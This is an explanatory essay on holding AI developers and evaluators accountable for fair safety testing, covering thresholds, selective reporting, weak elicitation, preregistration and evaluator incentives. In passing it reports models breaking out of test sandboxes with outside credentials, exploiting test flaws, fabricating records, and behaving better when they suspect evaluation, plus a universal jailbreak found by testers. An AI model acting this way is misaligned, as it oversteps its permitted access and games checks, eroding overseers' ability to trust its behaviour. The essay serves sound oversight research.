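# Holding AI developers and auditors accountable for fair safety evaluations

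## What a safety evaluation is and how it can be unfair

A safety evaluation is a test to judge how risky an AI model is. It may measure what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The developer, the company that builds the model and decides whether to release it, runs most of these tests and invites outsiders to run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, who can use it, and with what protections.

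Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because the developer holds the model, picks most of the tests, writes up the results and has a product to sell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely lets a reader tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Accountability means settling who must answer when testing is biased, leaves things out or goes wrong, and outside testers must answer too.

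### From a score to a release

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.1. It published them with a system card, a report in which a developer describes a model's tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is more than 200 pages long, and its pages on biology show how a developer uses test scores to make a decision.

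In two long tasks, Mythos 5.1 had to design a way of acquiring a dangerous virus from start to finish. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. In a third test, it had to produce DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, well short of the lowest level of concern Anthropic had defined.

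These numbers matter once someone compares them with a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold the model. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross this threshold and acts as though it does, so it runs filters that block dangerous requests in real time, controls who gets an exemption, pays people to find weaknesses and guards the model against theft. CB-2 covers a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It released Fable, with the filters, to the public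 and Mythos to vetted users. Test results can also stop a general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company kept the model from the general public because of its jump in capability.

A developer sets the thresholds in its safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do about the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the founding idea, from 2023, as an if-then commitment, in which the company takes certain precautions if a model exceeds a certain capability. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure as two stages, with capability assessed first and protections second. Lawmakers have since built on these frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, but the companies still write and can change them. Anthropic's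 original policy included a promise to pause development if protections fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Comparing a score such as 0.80 with a threshold such as CB-1 takes judgement, because the threshold is described in words. Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. In November 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged the model to be below that threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied the company's internal data and estimated that its models' benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier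 rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The commentator thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody can confidently rule out a doubling on such figures. The same post records that, the day after the release, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it had met the threshold, since its policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

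Both of Anthropic's statements can be true. METR's figure of 1.9 also covers acceleration from every cause, while the threshold concerns only the part due to AI, which helps Anthropic's case a little. But anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic thought it stood.

### What testers examine, and who they are

The virology tasks were capability tests, which measure what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best work. That effort is called elicitation, and it includes tools, prompts, extra training and repeated attempts. For several of the biology scores, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with most of its refusals trained out, because a refusal on a capability test looks the same as an inability.

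Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to do wrong. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, suspicion of being tested appeared in its output more often than in that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

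In a safeguard test, testers attack a model's protections. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found one attack pattern that worked for all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the institute's experts built custom software to carry the attack from one turn of the conversation to the next. Passing a safeguard test is no evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill, which someone could still use by stealing the model or getting around the filter.

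Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a company's practices as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an audit can cover things that no test of a released model can, such as models the company uses only internally, its defences against theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

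Developers do most of the testing in-house, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos 5.1. The developer's staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it, but they also work for the company whose launch date depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

Contracted evaluators are outside organisations, many of them nonprofits, that a developer invites to evaluate its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three jobs for them: running their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewing the developer's methods, and having subject experts try the model on realistic problems. Not all of them accept payment. Government institutes, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its UK counterpart, also test models before release,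 and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits these two with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems.

Auditors in the full sense, meaning outside parties who check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, are still scarce, but demand for them is growing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that in September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. That month Anthropic also announced an embedded assessment, in which staff of the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with access like an employee's. Some legislative proposals would have governments designate private bodies, known as independent verification organizations, to certify models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group,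 warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of this kind could protect AI companies more than people.

### A fair process and its three failures

A safety evaluation is fair if its methods and reporting do not bias the result toward what an interested party wants. It can be unfair in three main ways. In a hypothetical case that illustrates all three, a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a business's computer network.

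- **Biased:** the method favours one result. The testers give the model twenty minutes and no hacking tools, though a real intruder would have days and a full kit. The model fails, as it was always going to.
- **Selective:** only some results count or reach the reader. The testers run a proper version eight times and the model gets in three times. The system card reports the five failures and leaves out the successes as "faulty runs".
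- **Incomplete:** a relevant risk, system or condition goes untested. The testers try the model alone, and the company then sells it as a team of fifty agents working together.

You can quickly sort real cases by asking whether a result exists. If the set-up pushed an existing result up or down, the evaluation is biased. If somebody kept an existing result out of the count or the report, that is selection. If nobody ever produced the result, the evaluation is incomplete. None of this requires a bad motive, since a rushed team can bias a test without noticing.

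Bias can run toward alarm as easily as toward comfort. R-Judge is a benchmark that gives a model 571 records of AI agents at work and asks which are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Now take a "model" that answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, since it misses nothing, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, π. So its score is

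F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A rule that flags every record as unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 when 52.7% of the records are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that this score beats five of the 21 models on the benchmark, even though all of them can tell safe from unsafe to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini, the most careful of the 21 about false alarms, scored only slightly higher than the rule, at 0.702. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the safe and the unsafe records, so it doesn't reward flagging everything and gives the rule 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

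A fair evaluation can also mislead, because the science is young. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Results can also be harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. When the evaluator Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test. No one cheated, but a fair evaluator should still publish the 52% figure next to the reassuring score, as happened in this case.

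### Who gains from which result

A developer wants high scores on public capability rankings, because they help sell the product, and low scores on danger tests, because high ones bring delays and restrictions. Often the same skill raises both scores. Help Net Security describes a test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic presents the result as a reason for defenders to use the model, but it would also make the model attractive to attackers.

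So both too little and too much effort in a test deserve suspicion. In one UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skill, raising the model's working budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that stopped at 10 million would get a lower danger score without saying anything false. OpenAI, which is as tempted as any developer to report low danger scores, says that avoidable weakness in elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do) is a measurement failure. That is the right standard, and it is easy to check whether a company holds to it by comparing the effort behind its danger tests with the effort behind the scores in its launch announcement.

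There is some evidence of the pull toward low readings. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how fast the company's progress was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may well be the true motive, but the public still got a milder picture than insiders had.

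Evaluators have interests as well. A frightening finding brings attention, which can bring donors, clients and influence over policy. This is an inference from incentives. An evaluator could also feel pressure in the other direction, which is better documented. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported.

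For that reason, developers are owed fairness too. As OpenAI points out, a tester can overstate the danger by giving an attack a larger budget than any plausible attacker has. False alarms also harm people outside the company. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, including harmless ones. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured way to correct factual errors in an audit but bar them from influencing its conclusions. That limit is sensible, but OpenAI's published contract terms give the company more control, requiring evaluators to get its written approval before publishing work on its unreleased models.

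### Five questions of accountability

A demand to hold AI developers and auditors accountable has to be specific to mean anything. Answering five questions provides most of the necessary detail at every stage of an evaluation.

1. **Who answers?** A named company, evaluator or official.
2. **To whom?** The public, a board, a customer, a regulator or a court.
3. **For what?** The choice of tests, the way someone ran them, the report, or the decision that followed.
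4. **By which standard?** The company's own framework, a professional norm, a contract or a law.
5. **With what consequence?** A correction, a repeat of the test, lost business, a fine or damages.

For the biology decision on Mythos 5.1, the first three answers are easy: Anthropic is accountable, mostly to the public, for its judgement that the model crosses at most one threshold. The fourth is awkward because the main standard is a policy that Anthropic wrote. The fifth is weaker still, because outsiders can criticise the judgement but their criticism doesn't oblige the company to do anything. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* did criticise it, observing that most of the CB-2 judgement rests on the model's failings in exercises run by people.

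The first question is harder to answer when several parties share the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. No record shows that Kenya ran a model. Kenya can fairly be held accountable for the tasks it wrote, but not for runs it did not control. It would be equally wrong to treat its name on the report as assurance that those runs were sound. A developer that lists five outside testers in a system card encourages readers to make this second mistake.

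### Error, negligence and deception

A wrong result can come from honest error, negligence or deception, and these may look the same in a published report. An honest error is a mistake made despite reasonable care. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on April 7, 2026 and corrected it the next day. The original had attributed another model's quotation to Mythos Preview and had not used the latest findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Anthropic put a dated correction at the front of the document, which is about the right response to such a mistake, because harsher treatment would encourage companies to leave their mistakes uncorrected.

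Negligence is a failure to take the care that a competent evaluator would take. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator who skipped the review and published the 13-hour figure would not be lying, but would be careless, because this problem is now well known. That evaluator should at least repeat the work at its own expense, and perhaps also compensate anyone harmed by relying on the figure. The standard of care will keep rising as the field learns what goes wrong.

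Deception means somebody knew the truth and misstated or hid it. It calls for penalties, and it also casts doubt on everything else the same people have reported, so their earlier results should be rechecked. It is the hardest of the three for outsiders to establish. According to Brundage and colleagues, only their highest level of audit could rule out serious deception, and they judge that level to be out of reach for now.

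Telling the three apart requires evidence of what people knew and when they knew it, so routine records are valuable. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, asks evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. In the invented example of the developer with three "faulty runs", a log entry noting a server crash, written before anyone saw the scores, would clear the company. If the only explanation dates from the week after, the company has much more to explain.

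## Setting the test plan before the results are known

Like a log entry that predates the scores, a test plan written before the first run can be good evidence because nobody could have tailored it to the results. If the plan states what the developer will test, how hard it will try and which result would change its decision, readers can later see where the developer departed from it. Other research fields call this preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for AI evaluations and says evaluators should write, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model.

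### What the plan has to fix

A plan should settle eight things. Each of them, left open, gives somebody a way to steer the result.

| What to fix | How leaving it open steers the result | The trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | The developer drops a risk after an early test goes badly | A risk named in the safety framework has no result in the system card |
| Model version | Testers examine a milder version than the one customers get | Version names or dates don't match, and users see different behaviour |
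| Tests | Staff try several and keep the most comforting | A familiar test vanishes between one model and the next without a reason |
| Threshold | Someone moves the line, or decides what it means, after seeing the score | The wording of the threshold is newer than the result |
| Elicitation effort | Staff stop improving the prompts and tools once the score looks comfortable | Scores were still rising when the budget ran out |
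| Number of runs | Staff repeat the test and keep the run they like | Run counts differ from test to test, or the numbering has gaps |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends at the first good result | The last run is also the best one for the developer |
| Who may change the plan | A manager with a launch date to meet waives a test | Changes carry no date, or the launch team approved them |

An outsider can use these traces to decide which records to ask for, though most of the traces can have innocent explanations. For example, a test planned for ten runs can end up with seven because a machine crashed or the launch week was hectic.

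Differences between model versions have caused confusion. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose quickly to second place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and people who tried the model couldn't see why. The likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, tuned for conversation.

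A model can also change under the same name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview at its launch in April 2026 and a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the model) a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint broke through a simulated network called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and solved "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. A safety result for "Mythos Preview" therefore means little unless evaluators name the checkpoint they tested.

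The last row of the table protects the others. Plans sometimes have to change, so somebody needs the power to change them. That person should not have seen the scores or be responsible for the launch date.

### How five runs can hide a dangerous model

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model succeeds at 20% or more of a set of dangerous tasks. The model's true success rate is 22%, so it should get the safeguards. The test has 50 tasks, which means that the model stays below the threshold if it solves nine or fewer. The probability of that in one run is

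P(X ≤ 9) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.22^k × 0.78^(50−k), summed over k = 0 to 9, ≈ 0.313

So a single honest run misses the danger about three times in ten. That is bad luck and nobody's fault. Now suppose the developer does five independent runs and reports the lowest. All five have to reach the threshold for the danger to show, so the chance of a reassuring report is

1 − (1 − 0.313)^5 ≈ 0.847

The model now passes more than eight times in ten. The lowest score of the five runs averages about 15%, and every number in the report would be genuine.

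A loose stopping rule has the same effect. A developer that reruns the test until a score falls below 20%, giving up after five tries, also succeeds 85% of the time, and more than half the time it succeeds within two runs. Pooling all five runs into one result on 250 tasks would cut the chance of a miss to about one in five. Extra runs can therefore make a test better or much worse, depending on a one-line rule for when to stop and whether to pool the results.

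The exact wording of the threshold also matters. If the developer decides that exactly 20% still counts as safe, a run with ten successes also passes, and the two probabilities rise to 0.445 and 0.947. An evaluator who wants an alarming result can instead report the highest of several runs. For a model with a true rate of 18%, the highest of five runs reaches the threshold 93% of the time.

These figures assume that every task has the same 22% chance of success, that tasks don't affect one another, and that the runs are independent, as they would be if each drew 50 new tasks from a large pool. Scores usually vary less when every run repeats the same 50 tasks, so picking the lowest run has less effect. In the extreme case, a model that always solves the same 11 tasks and never the other 39 scores 22% every time, and picking the lowest run makes no difference. A fault that spoils many tasks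 at once, such as a broken tool, makes scores vary more.

A plan can include a margin for error. If the developer agrees to treat the model as safe only when it solves five tasks or fewer, a model with a true rate of exactly 20% passes less than 5% of the time. The 22% model passes 2% of the time on one run, and 11% of the time if the developer picks the lowest of five runs. But this stricter test also causes false alarms. A model with a true rate of 15% would fail it nearly eight times in ten. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of error, but slowly. It would take nearly 1,200 tasks to bring the 22% model's chance of scoring below 20% down to 5%.

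### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among results comes from a ranking where developers want high scores, so they keep the highest. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their strengths, β:

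P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The method works if each score is an unbiased estimate of one model's strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that some developers were breaking this condition by entering many private variants of a model and publishing only the best. Their data covered two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted no private variants from academic labs, 10 from Google, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for vision models.

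The mathematics is the mirror image of the five runs. Each score contains some luck, so the expected value of the highest is above the expected value of any single one:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

To check this on the real ranking, the team entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the advantage of entering more variants, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, so I would put little weight on either number.

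Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the same ranking, as the paper discloses.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the true advantage at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also said that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, and that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

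The operators have the better case on the size of the effect. The margins on the identical copies were around 20 points either way. If those are ordinary 95% intervals, chance alone would raise the best of 27 identical entries by roughly 20 points, which is more than 11 but far less than 100. Singh and colleagues are still right about the principle, and it matters more for safety evaluations because a release decision often rests on the first score, whereas a popularity ranking collects new votes after launch that gradually correct a lucky one.

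Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy it published in April (Arena, 2026), it marks the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can pause it. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it retires, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had been dropped without notice, when the official list had 47.

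But developers may still enter several private variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants whose scores they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, perhaps at three at a time. Arena did neither. Its rules now deal fairly well with luck and swapped versions but much less well with secrecy.

### Trying too little

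Weak elicitation, or not trying very hard to bring out a model's skills, is the main way a danger test understates risk. One reason is that it leaves almost no records, while picking the best of several runs leaves records that somebody might find. The other is that the errors mostly understate what a model can do. Unless the test is flawed, a model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks, but a short budget, a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a refusal can each hide a skill it has.

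AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows how much the budget can matter. It is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, cost would have been a poor reason to stop a run early. In May, AISI was capping its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledged was low. A tester who applied that cap to Zero Energy would have stopped the median run after about 3% of its tokens and very probably recorded a failure.

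Even with this budget, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. Better supporting software, more tokens or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had helped the models by letting them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. When an evaluator discloses what could have made its results too low as well as too high, readers have good reason to trust the rest of its findings.

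One practical way to expose weak elicitation is to state the testing budget in advance and then publish what the testers used. The statement should cover tokens, time and attempts per task, the tools available, the hours staff may spend improving prompts, and whether safeguards will be on. If the report also gives scores at several budget levels, readers can see whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. If they were, the final score is a lower bound, and the developer should treat it as one when comparing it with a threshold.

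A developer can also give the model to a second team that gains nothing from a low score. Suppose the developer's staff get the model to solve 6 of 50 tasks and the second team gets it to solve 15. If both teams were equally good at drawing out the model's abilities, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The first team then has to explain what it did differently. This only works if the second team has enough time to build its own set-up and does so, since it would otherwise inherit the first team's mistakes.

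If testers keep adjusting their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, they fit the prompts to those tasks and the score comes out too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for early experiments, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final test.

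That advice is sound, but it makes the final score of a small test less reliable. With 50 tasks, only 10 to 15 would be left for the final score. A model with a true success rate of 30% would score below a 20% threshold about 4% of the time on 50 tasks and about 15% of the time on 10. The network says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb. A developer with 50 tasks should write more before dividing them up.

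### When judgement takes the place of a number

Sometimes no test measures what a threshold describes, and staff have to judge. For example, no benchmark score corresponds to replacing rare weapons experts, so Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 reached the CB-2 threshold. It decided that the model falls short, but acknowledged in the system card that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty", and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

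In the same system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said that recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic left the threshold unchanged and based the new rating on its judgement about incidents instead of a new score.

Both decisions seem reasonable, and the second is more believable because it went against the company's commercial interest. But an outsider can't easily tell what would have led to a different answer. If "low" can become "moderate" only when senior staff feel worried enough, nobody outside can check whether they applied the same standard to the next model. A numerical threshold doesn't remove this problem either, as the argument over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed showed, because the company also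 has to settle how to measure.

A plan that relies on judgement should name the people who will judge, the evidence they will see and some examples of findings that would change their decision. The judges should write down their individual views before discussing them, so that any minority doubts stay on the record. When a developer changes a threshold, it should announce the change before it has scores for the next model. It should then report that model's results against both the old and new thresholds, so that readers can see whether the change affected the decision.

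### Models that suspect a test

Even a perfect test plan can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

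A figure that high leaves testers with almost nothing to compare. In a test with 500 samples, only 20 would be free of visible suspicion, and those 20 might be unusual in other ways. They might also contain hidden suspicion, since a model can detect that it is being tested without showing this in its written reasoning. The problem also seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

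Models may behave better when they think someone is checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference (57% against 53%).

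OpenAI found the opposite pattern in another setting. In a study published in November 2026, its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings during programming work, then compared the results with similar moments in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the test's aim seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material.

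The study covered only six models and matched tests with real cases approximately. But it shows that nobody can correct for suspicion by assuming that the true behaviour is worse than the score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a test like this can help rank models even when it gets the actual rate of bad behaviour wrong. That error is a problem if the plan compares the rate with a threshold.

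Developers could do more to measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair. A test plan can't stop a model from suspecting a test, but it can include a comparison with real use and set in advance how much a clean result will count if most of the samples show suspicion.

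### What advance registration costs

The most serious objection to registering plans is that developers can train on a published test, by accident or on purpose, and it may then stop working. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard isn't the live ranking, but a registered safety test would usually be a fixed benchmark too. Publishing tasks on weapons or hacking could also help someone misuse them.

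This is a reason to keep the tasks private, but the rest of the plan can still be public. In a paper summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets. A developer could publish the number of tasks, the budget and the threshold, and deposit the tasks with an outside body. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. With a hash alone, a developer could register five plans and later reveal the most convenient one, so the outside body also has to count the plans registered.

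A better objection is that a fixed plan is too rigid. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A team bound to that one test would have learned that the model was very capable, but little about the limits of its abilities. Some of the most useful testing can't follow a script. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour in a model and adapt each attempt to its last response, so nobody could register the exact attempts in advance. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones.

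A developer can register the budget for open-ended searching and promise to report what it finds, including runs it would otherwise leave out. When the search turns up a problem, the developer can build a fixed test for it, as OpenAI does, and run that test on new cases. This lets the developer explore freely but base the release decision on the score from a test that nobody adjusted after seeing the results.

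The hardest part of setting a test plan in advance is that models change quickly. A plan written for one checkpoint may be out of date a month later, and OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. So a plan needs an expiry date and a rule about which changes to the model require a new test. Developers will find this annoying because they will have to repeat expensive work close to launch, but otherwise they would be releasing one model based on tests of another.

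The benefits of registration outweigh these drawbacks for any test that decides whether a model gets released or which safeguards it needs. Registration makes less sense for early research, where most ideas fail and nobody relies on the results. Small evaluators may struggle to do all of it, and the network doesn't say what they should prioritise. France's evaluation institute sensibly suggests, in advice AISI also summarises, that they begin by stating which decision the work will inform and what results would change the next step. This takes an afternoon at most, and everyone can hold the developer to that statement when the scores come in.

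## Choosing and paying the evaluator

A test plan still leaves the evaluator a lot to decide, such as how thoroughly to investigate an odd result, whether to call a risk "low" or "moderate", and which doubts to include in the summary. An evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill has a reason to decide these points in the developer's favour. Most evaluators of AI models need that goodwill, because they can do the work only when a developer agrees to it or orders it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company controls the terms in both cases.

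### How incentives shape a finding without a lie

The most obvious source of bias is an evaluator's wish to be hired again. Suppose a model completes six of the ten stages of a simulated attack. An evaluator could truthfully write "the model failed to complete the attack" or "the model got most of the way", and one who hopes for next year's contract will be drawn to the first, milder sentence. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries. It describes auditors chosen by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection", while those appointed by a public body have to show quality to win the next job. This description summarises earlier research, not the paper's own measurements.

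Continued access can matter even more than money, because an evaluator with no models to test has nothing to publish. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is good evidence that evaluators feel this pressure, but it is second-hand and identifies no softened finding, so it only weakly shows how the pressure affects their reports. Brundage and colleagues, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, describe the same pressure. Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers of access, with only METR at the top so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lower tiers have an extra reason to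 avoid displeasing Anthropic, since it decides who moves up.

Equity can give individual evaluators a financial reason to avoid unfavorable findings. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some of the people with the right skills come from the developers and may still hold shares they can't sell for some time. Someone holding $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if an unfavorable report lowered the share price by 5%.

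The prospect of a job at an AI developer can also influence evaluators. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reported in June 2026 that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in economics, philosophy and political science. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, had just joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. Nothing about the move is improper, but an evaluator who might want a similar job in two years has a reason to avoid displeasing a developer now.

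Donors choose which questions get money, but they rarely ask for a particular finding. If an evaluator's donors mostly fear that humanity will lose control of AI, its staff will test for that, and harm to teenagers who confide in a chatbot may go untested even if no one distorts the results. Donor funding therefore leads to incomplete evaluations more often than biased ones. Kalkar and colleagues similarly complain that current plans for independent verification organizations mostly concern catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models.

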